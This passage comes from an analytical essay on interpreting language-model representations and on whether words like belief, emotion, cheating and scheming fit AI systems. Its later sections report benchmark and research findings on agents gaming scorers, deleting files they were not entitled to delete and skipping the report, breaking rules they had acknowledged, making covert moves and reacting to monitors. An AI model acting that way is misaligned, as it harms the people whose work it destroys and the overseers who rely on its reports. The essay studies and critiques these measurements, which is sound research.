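That advice about what to prefer is sensible, but it doesn't show that all the divisions are merely useful. Chemists can sort atoms by element or, more finely, by isotope, and both divisions exist whether or not anyone uses them. A broad feature for dogs and a narrow one for puppies could be real in the same way. Researchers could test this as Regnault tested thermometers, by training autoencoders on different texts, with feature lists of different lengths and different random starting points, and seeing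 which features keep turning up. Features that appeared with only one setting would probably be products of the method.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a more ambitious claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text, because there is one world for them to represent. If they are right, the way a model groups things would be objective in the strictest sense, since it would reflect divisions that exist independently of the model and the people who trained it.

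To test this, researchers have to compare vectors that may have different lengths and whose individual numbers mean nothing outside their own model. Kernel alignment avoids this problem by comparing relations between items. For example, a vision model gets a set of photographs and a language model gets their captions. For each model, the researcher makes a table, here called a kernel, of how similar the model's vectors are for every pair of items, as in representational similarity analysis. The models are aligned if their tables show the same pattern.

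A common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. After adjusting both tables so that every row and column averages zero, the researcher computes

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

where *K*ᵢⱼ and *L*ᵢⱼ are the entries for items *i* and *j* in the two tables. The result is 1 if the tables match apart from scale. CKA takes account of all the similarities at once, so it measures global structure. A more local measure, neighbour overlap, asks only which items are closest. For each photograph, the researcher lists the ten nearest others according to each model and counts how many names appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, and found that it rose with the models' ability.

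Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of these scores rise for two reasons unrelated to a shared world. The first is the width of the models, meaning the length of their vectors. If the vectors are long and random, any two different items are about equally dissimilar, so both tables are nearly uniform except where an item is compared with itself. The tables therefore look alike, and CKA is high although the models have nothing in common. The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

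The correction is to shuffle the captions a few hundred times, so that each photograph goes with the wrong text, and recompute the score each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. The corrected score counts only the similarity above a threshold that about 95% of the shuffled scores do not exceed. Suppose two small models score 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30. The corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. Two larger models might score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42, which also gives about 0.14, so their higher raw score does not reflect greater agreement.

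Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with their captions. For each measure, they calculated how closely similarity tracked the language model's ability, as a correlation:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard adjustment for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap (ten nearest) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

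The trend in global similarity mostly disappeared, while the trend in neighbour overlap barely changed. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods, and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. All 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but the results weaken the evidence that global similarity grows as models improve.

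Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in turn dispute the correction. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they argue that the global trend can vanish because of how the correction treats the best match over layers. The similarity expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so the correction lowers the scores of some models more than others. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and the researchers could predict the drop from features of each model alone. When they instead compared fixed layers, prepared as in the original study, the corrected trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

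Shi and colleagues also examine a different challenge, the finding that neighbour overlap collapsed when researchers used many more images. Among 1,000 images, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%, so two models must agree on much finer distinctions to get the same score. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this. More generally, they argue that critics and defenders use tests of different strength. Requiring two models to agree on every distance is stricter than requiring them to agree on every neighbour, because models can share neighbours without sharing distances.

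These groups disagree about which similarities two models must share to count as having the same representation, and about what to subtract as chance, but they don't dispute one another's arithmetic. Depression researchers who pooled different rating scales had to make the same kind of choice, often without noticing. The groups comparing models have all stated their measures, so others can see which conclusions depend on them.

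### Why alignment does not fix content

Landau and Keren think that even perfect measurements would not establish the Platonic hypothesis in its strong form. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Kernel alignment shows that two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways.
2. An internal state can correlate with many things at once, including objects, the light they reflect and the background against which people photograph them.
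3. Correlation alone does not determine which of these the state represents. This is Fodor's disjunction problem.
4. So two models can be well aligned while it remains unsettled what either of them represents, or whether it represents anything.
5. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures.

The argument is sound against the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality itself. But as Landau and Keren acknowledge, one can also read the hypothesis more modestly, as a prediction that models will converge on the same statistics of whatever produces their data. That prediction needs no theory of content, and the measurements are directly relevant to it.

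Landau and Keren also present the findings of Gröger and colleagues as a practical case of the disjunction problem, because larger models have more room for accidental correlations. This conflates two problems. Shuffling the captions removes similarity that arises by chance, but it cannot remove the disjunction problem, which concerns real correlations, such as the one between dogs and the light they reflect.

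Kernel alignment also does not identify the vehicles of representation. Rotating all of a model's vectors together can change every number in them while preserving the similarities between them. Two models can therefore have identical similarity tables even if no neuron behaves the same way in both.

Models may also agree for reasons other than the world's structure. Gröger and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes convergence to similar training data, scale and objectives. Most models learn from what people chose to photograph and write, and two raters who learned from the same manual will also agree. To check for a shared source of agreement, Regnault would have built thermometers from different glass. A comparable test would train one model on human captions and another on recordings that no one selected for human interest, such as weather station and radar readings, and then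 measure how far they agree about the things both cover. If they still agreed, shared human habits would be a less likely explanation.

### Harding's criteria

Landau and Keren suggest that researchers find out what a model's states do in a particular task, and how they contribute to success and failure. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had turned a similar idea into a procedure in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses her three criteria, which apply to a set of activations, a property and a task. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

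For grammatical number, a selective probe would be evidence that the activations carry the information, and a change in the verb after adding the plural direction would be evidence that the model uses it. The same intervention can also provide evidence of misrepresentation. In such an experiment, the subject is "key", the researcher shifts the activations to where they usually are for "keys", and the model writes "are". If the activations represent the subject's number, they now misrepresent it, which explains the wrong verb. The criteria therefore let experiments test the claim that a model represents something.

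*Representation in large language models* disagrees with Harding on two points. It objects to tying representation to a task, because we then lose explanations that hold across tasks. If the same activations guide the verb in one sentence and a pronoun in the next, it seems better to say once that they represent number than to say it separately for each task. The paper also rejects her requirement about error. Harding, like Shea, bases this requirement on the idea that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success within a particular task.

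The experiment on number also does not fully settle what the direction represents. It might represent a plural subject, or only that "are" is a likely next word. Either interpretation would fit the same labels in most sentences, and adding the direction would change the verb in both cases. Researchers with full access to the model can quickly distinguish the two through ordinary experiments on sentences where the subject's number affects something other than a verb, such as a later choice between "it" and "they".

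Even after the experiments, we can't call the activations wrong unless we know what they are for. A model's history is in one respect easier to study than an animal's, because its developers know the training objective and can keep the data, whereas biologists have to reconstruct what evolution selected. Shea's theory counts learning as a source of function, so on that theory a model's training history could give the activations a content. But the objective in the first stage of training a language model is to predict the next word, and activations that merely made "are" more likely would have served that objective just as well as activations that tracked how many keys there were. We can therefore know what training rewarded without knowing which of the properties that helped to earn the reward is the content.

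### Whether interpretability is still an early-stage science

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by finding their internal mechanisms, is about a decade old in its current form. People in the field often call it "pre-paradigmatic", borrowing from Kuhn, who thought that a science begins without a shared framework and matures when it acquires one. Tan (2024) took this view in *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, and recalled Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic research as gathering facts more or less at random. He also cited a thought experiment about applying neuroscientists' methods to a microprocessor, a device that engineers understand completely. Removing parts to see what stops working reveals very little about how the microprocessor is organised.

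A joke published with the essay describes an imaginary researcher who has found a quantity that goes up when a system gets warmer. It also goes up when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it must be "polysemantic", the field's word for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The quantity is presumably entropy, which is a single thing, but a researcher without a theory of heat would not know that.

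Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability has a paradigm and has already gone through two waves, or small paradigms, within it. In his view, the second wave has recently entered what Kuhn would call a crisis, and a third may be about to begin. He thinks it unfortunate that the field inherited its paradigm from the study of brains, where computational research has proved very hard.

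Tan and Sharkey can both be right, because a field can have a paradigm without having a good one. Researchers in the field share tools, standard examples and working assumptions, above all that networks encode features along directions. Students in one laboratory can therefore continue the work of another. But researchers have not agreed on the field's basic units, so interpretability is still an early-stage science. Sutter and colleagues list three incompatible views of how networks encode information, and even those who accept the linear view have no agreed way to count features, because of feature splitting. The reflex programme also had a paradigm, with a textbook unit and a standard preparation, well before anyone had shown that the unit existed outside that preparation.

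Williams and colleagues think philosophers can help at this stage. Besides separating vehicle from content, philosophers can remind researchers that behaviour is evidence about mechanisms. Odd mistakes and patterns of breakdown can rule out an algorithm before anyone looks inside the network. Philosophers have no agreed theory of content, but they can say which further experiment a claim would need. "The model has a feature for plurals" might mean that a probe can read grammatical number from the activations, that the model uses those activations to choose verbs, or that the activations can misrepresent the subject's number. Each reading requires a different test.

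## Belief, emotion, cheating and other mental words applied to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs misleading names, which he called wishful mnemonics. Programmers usually name code after its purpose, which does no harm if they know how to achieve that purpose, as with a routine called SORT. But nobody knew how to make a program understand English, and McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, including the researcher.

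McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. The researcher could also name it after what it does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. The researcher would then be proposing that understanding consists partly of finding where paths through a network meet, which other people can dispute. McDermott also criticised Conniver, a programming language he had helped to write, for calling its multiple databases "contexts", as if understanding a sentence in context would be easy. He thought that the behaviourists had ruined the words "response" and "learning" in the same way.

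Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt found the same habit in machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They described "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meanings carry connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "thought vectors", "curiosity" and "fear", which Lipton himself had used for a second network that estimated how soon a system was likely to reach a disastrous state. The system received a penalty based on the estimate. They thought researchers could still use these words to point to a useful source of ideas if they qualified them properly.

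Some of the field's basic vocabulary has the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a "reward" is a number the training procedure uses to adjust a network's weights. The word suggests something the network wants, but a network could receive high rewards throughout training without representing that number.

These complaints all make the same argument. A researcher measures something and gives it an everyday name. Things that normally go by that name have other properties too, so readers expect those properties here, even though the researcher hasn't measured them. These inferences may be true, but the measurement doesn't support them. A critic of a particular word still has to say which inference it encourages and what evidence for it is missing.

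### Belief

Researchers can sometimes use a probe on a language model's activations to detect whether the sentence it has just processed is true. Some describe this as reading the model's beliefs, and hope to build a lie detector from it. But "belief" suggests more than a detectable difference between true and false sentences. People's beliefs are roughly consistent with one another, and people act on them.

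The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein made requirements out of such expectations in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like:

1. **Accuracy:** the state is usually right about subjects on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
2. **Coherence:** what it indicates about one sentence fits what it indicates about logically related ones.
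3. **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, so a direction found with sentences about cities also works for sentences about chemistry.
4. **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy is not enough. For example, a probe might give "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.90. These add up to 1.85, when they should add up to 1. The probe may have detected only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

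In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann retested two well-known methods for reading beliefs from activations and found real failures of this kind. Probes that did well on plain statements could do badly on statements containing "not". They also pointed out that, instead of truth, a state might track something close to it, such as whether most people accept a sentence. This possibility is a form of the disjunction problem.

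Other studies have met some of the conditions. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported that true and false statements differ along two directions in activation space. One direction separates true from false whether or not the statement contains a negation, and the other reverses when the statement is negated. Earlier probes had mixed the two. A classifier that separated them was 94% accurate, and the same pattern appeared in several families of models. This is good evidence of coherence and uniformity. The best-known evidence of use comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a model's activations along a truth direction and made the model more likely to label false statements true, or true ones false.

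However, the output in that experiment was a verdict on a sentence, and a belief should affect much more than such verdicts. If an intervention made a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also give directions to Rome when asked how to visit the tower. If only the verdicts changed, it would be more accurate to say that the direction controls how the model labels sentences.

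A probe that met all four conditions still wouldn't be a lie detector. On most accounts, lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive someone. When a model writes dialogue for a dishonest character, the probe may classify sentences as false even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether today's most advanced models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

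### Emotion

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for something like emotions in one of its language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

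They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They called each result an emotion vector. Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they found the main ways activations vary on emotionally neutral text and removed these from the vectors.

The vectors passed several tests. Each was active on new texts about its emotion, and on messages that never named it. For example, a message from a user who had lost a job and received an eviction notice activated the "desperate" vector. The researchers also varied only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, so they were not simply responding to emotional words.

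To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The researchers used the model's choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

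Sofroniew and colleagues then added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities, left the other half unchanged, and repeated the choices. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model would pick an activity over one that previously had the same score about 77% of the time after the gain and about 15% of the time after the loss. Across the 35 vectors tested, a vector's correlation with the scores before the intervention predicted its effect well (r = 0.85). The researchers also report that the vectors influence how often the model attempts blackmail, flatters users or cheats on tasks.

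They call all this "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They say these may work quite differently from human emotions and do not imply that the model feels anything. They also found that a vector reflects whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, such as the user's or a story character's, rather than keeping track of any one individual's emotional state. They found no lasting activity that would correspond to a mood, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation and might track a mood that way.

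Within these limits the claim is well supported. But "emotion" on its own suggests at least two things that the experiments do not show: that the model feels something, which the researchers disclaim, and that the emotion is the model's own. Someone in a good mood can use the concept of sadness to follow the plot of a sad novel. The experiment on preferences doesn't by itself distinguish having an emotion from using the concept of it, because the researchers added the vectors to the words that described an activity. Adding the "hostile" vector may have put the model into something like a hostile state, or it may have made the activity seem hostile. To find out which, they could add the vector to a neutral passage before the question and see whether the model's choices shift as a hostile person's would.

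The name has already led to one unsupported inference. The researchers' list had 171 words and their method produced one vector for each, so a list of 300 words would have produced 300 vectors. Yet *Anthropic Identifies ‘Emotional Vectors’ Inside Claude That Can Influence AI Behavior*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the research as a study of how the model represents and simulates 171 human-like emotions.

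### Cheating

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents (models that can run commands and edit files) "cheat to complete ordinary tasks". The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

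*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts three kinds of shortcut as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

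In everyday English, a person who cheats knows the rule and breaks it to gain something. The agent in this example may have done that, or it may have failed to check whether anyone needed the file, or it may have checked and misread the answer. In all three cases, the file would be missing and the report unwritten. The definition concerns what the agent did, so a score of 62.8% measures how often a model took such shortcuts, not how often it understood that they were wrong.

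The average also doesn't show how the shortcuts are distributed across scenarios. A model that cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 scores 8%, the same as a model that cheats in 8% of the runs of every scenario, even though the first model's problem is confined to two scenarios. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is still far too large to be noise.

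IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, cheating 11% of the time, and the next lowest was 39%, for another company's model. On Gray Swan's test, by contrast, several OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. The two tests may not cover the same versions or the same shortcuts, so both results could be right, but "how often a model cheats" is evidently not a single quantity that both tests measure. IT Brew nevertheless calls Opus 5.5 the most "trustworthy" model and the runner-up the next most "honest", though a count of shortcuts doesn't establish either trait.

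The cheating rate also depends heavily on what an agent has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had seen no earlier work, 33% of them cheated. Telling agents that such work would be accepted arguably comes close to giving them permission. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A low rate may therefore depend as much on the opportunities to cheat in a test as on the model.

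Researchers have put much effort into detecting cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three methods on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspectors and such judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants loopholes so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. Astronomers used artificial stars in a similar way to check their timing. The US standards agency NIST had people check every successful cheat it reported, but still warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. These precautions make the counts of shortcuts more reliable, but the counts still do not measure intent.

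Some evidence bears on intent. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the research group METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. Britain's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, so the agent has at least had the chance to learn what is forbidden. The Decoder reports that in the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

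An agent that writes down a rule and then breaks it has not missed the rule, so its behavior fits the everyday meaning of "cheat" much better than a missing file does. Written reasoning can also be evidence against cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the episodes included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. They may have been making excuses, or they may have misjudged what the task allowed. A researcher could test this by stating the rule more plainly and seeing whether the exploit stops.

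### Scheming and the signing apes

"Scheming" implies even more than "cheating", because a schemer hides a goal and plans around the people who might discover it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In a famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace trained another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first believed Nim was making sentences. When he studied videotapes of Nim signing, he found that Nim's teachers had prompted many of the signs and Nim often copied what they had just signed.

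Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the work on scheming likewise attributes human traits too readily, relies on striking anecdotes and lacks a clear theory of what scheming is. If a model threatens someone in an invented story, for example, researchers need to know how often it does so, and whether it still does when the story gives it no reason to. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that the model is only continuing the story they began.

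The best reply is to run such comparisons rather than rely on anecdotes, and some researchers have. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, designed with Apollo Research, that count "covert actions", meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. The researchers then measured the effect of training two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they act. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

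The definition of a covert action includes the word "deliberate", so anyone who counts covert actions has already made a judgment about the model's mind. The count is also only a proxy for scheming. OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers it up, and who looks law-abiding from outside if he does it well. Similarly, fewer detected covert actions could mean that a model schemes less or that it hides its scheming better. OpenAI acknowledges that models may behave well because they recognise that they are being tested, and that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

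A defender of this research can also say that it is more urgent than the ape studies were. Nobody was in danger if Nim could not form a sentence, whereas an agent that disables its monitor is a problem whatever we call it. That is a good reason to report the disabled monitor immediately, but it doesn't justify calling it scheming without further tests, because calling it scheming also makes a prediction about what the agent will do elsewhere, especially when it thinks nobody is watching.

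### The case for mental words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of using mental words for machines. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. This works much better than trying to predict them from its circuits or its program, which is hopelessly slow. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. He thought that if people can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way, it has beliefs in the only sense that matters. On his view, researchers can say that a model has a belief without first finding that belief inside it.

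This makes mental words testable, as Vaid's experiments show. An agent that wants its work accepted and believes the record should copy a cheat labelled "accepted" and avoid one labelled "rejected". Nearly every agent copied the accepted cheat, but most also copied the rejected one. If agents simply imitated whatever they saw, the label would make no difference, but it made some. So neither explanation is enough by itself. The mental description was still useful because it made a definite prediction that partly failed.

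Supposedly neutral words carry assumptions too. "Covert action" includes a judgment about purpose, and "error" assumes that something has a function. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses the example of desert ants to show that even "path planning" is disputed. Researchers who think of intelligence as one universal capacity say that ants and humans solve the same navigation problem in different ways. Those who think there are many kinds of intelligence reply that the problem is shared only from the viewpoint of the person comparing them. Replacing "the ant knows the way home" with "the ant performs path planning" does not avoid that dispute.

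Avoiding mental words can also hide a real similarity. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this mistake "anthropodenial" in the case of animals. Such a similarity is more plausible in language models than in many other machines, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that predicts human writing will probably benefit from representing emotions. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they also suggest that carefully calibrated anthropomorphism may help people align these models. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* raises the possibility that studying the models could clarify what emotions do for humans.

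McDermott's remedy has a drawback here. A researcher who had called the "desperate" vector G0034 would have had little reason to ask whether it affects blackmail. The name suggested an experiment whose result could have been negative. One could measure how much the names help by giving one group of researchers the vectors' names and another group only the texts that most activate each vector, then asking both to predict the effects of adding each vector. The names would be useful if the first group predicted better, and McDermott's warning would apply if it predicted worse.

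### One finding in three wordings

Suppose that researchers run the shared-storage task 100 times, and that in 30 runs the agent deletes a file that another team is using and files no report. They could describe the result in three ways:

| Wording | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **Procedure:** "In 30 of 100 runs, the agent deleted a file in use and filed no report." | A record of each run and a stated rule for counting |
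| **Functional claim:** "The agent registers that a file is in use, but deletes it when that is the easiest way to free enough space." | Runs that vary whether the file is in use and how easy the alternatives are, and an intervention on the internal state that registers its use |
| **Mental claim:** "The agent knew that it should not delete the file, did so to finish the task, and kept quiet about it." | Evidence that it had the relevant belief and goal, and that it left out the report in order to conceal the deletion |

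The researchers have to change the task to move from the first wording to the second. They could clearly label the file "in use" in half of the runs, and add another large file the agent can safely delete in half of the labelled runs and half of the unlabelled ones. If the agent deletes labelled files just as often when it has a safe alternative, the functional claim is false. If it avoids them whenever it has an alternative, the label is affecting its choice. The researchers could then find the activations that distinguish labelled from unlabelled files, shift those activations, and see whether the agent treats an unlabelled file as one in use.

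The third wording needs evidence from outside this task. If the agent knows that the file is in use, it should be able to use that information in other ways, for example to answer a question from the other team or to estimate how much work the deletion would destroy. Researchers can check for such a belief using Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. To test for concealment, they could vary whether anyone would discover the deletion without a report. If the agent reports the deletion only when people would find out anyway, it is behaving as if it wants to hide something. If it leaves out the report equally often in both cases, it probably isn't hiding anything.

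If the agent passed all these tests, Dennett would say that it knew and that it cheated. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires consciousness would disagree, and further runs of the storage task would not settle the question. But both would agree on when the agent is likely to delete a file and which changes to the task would stop it.
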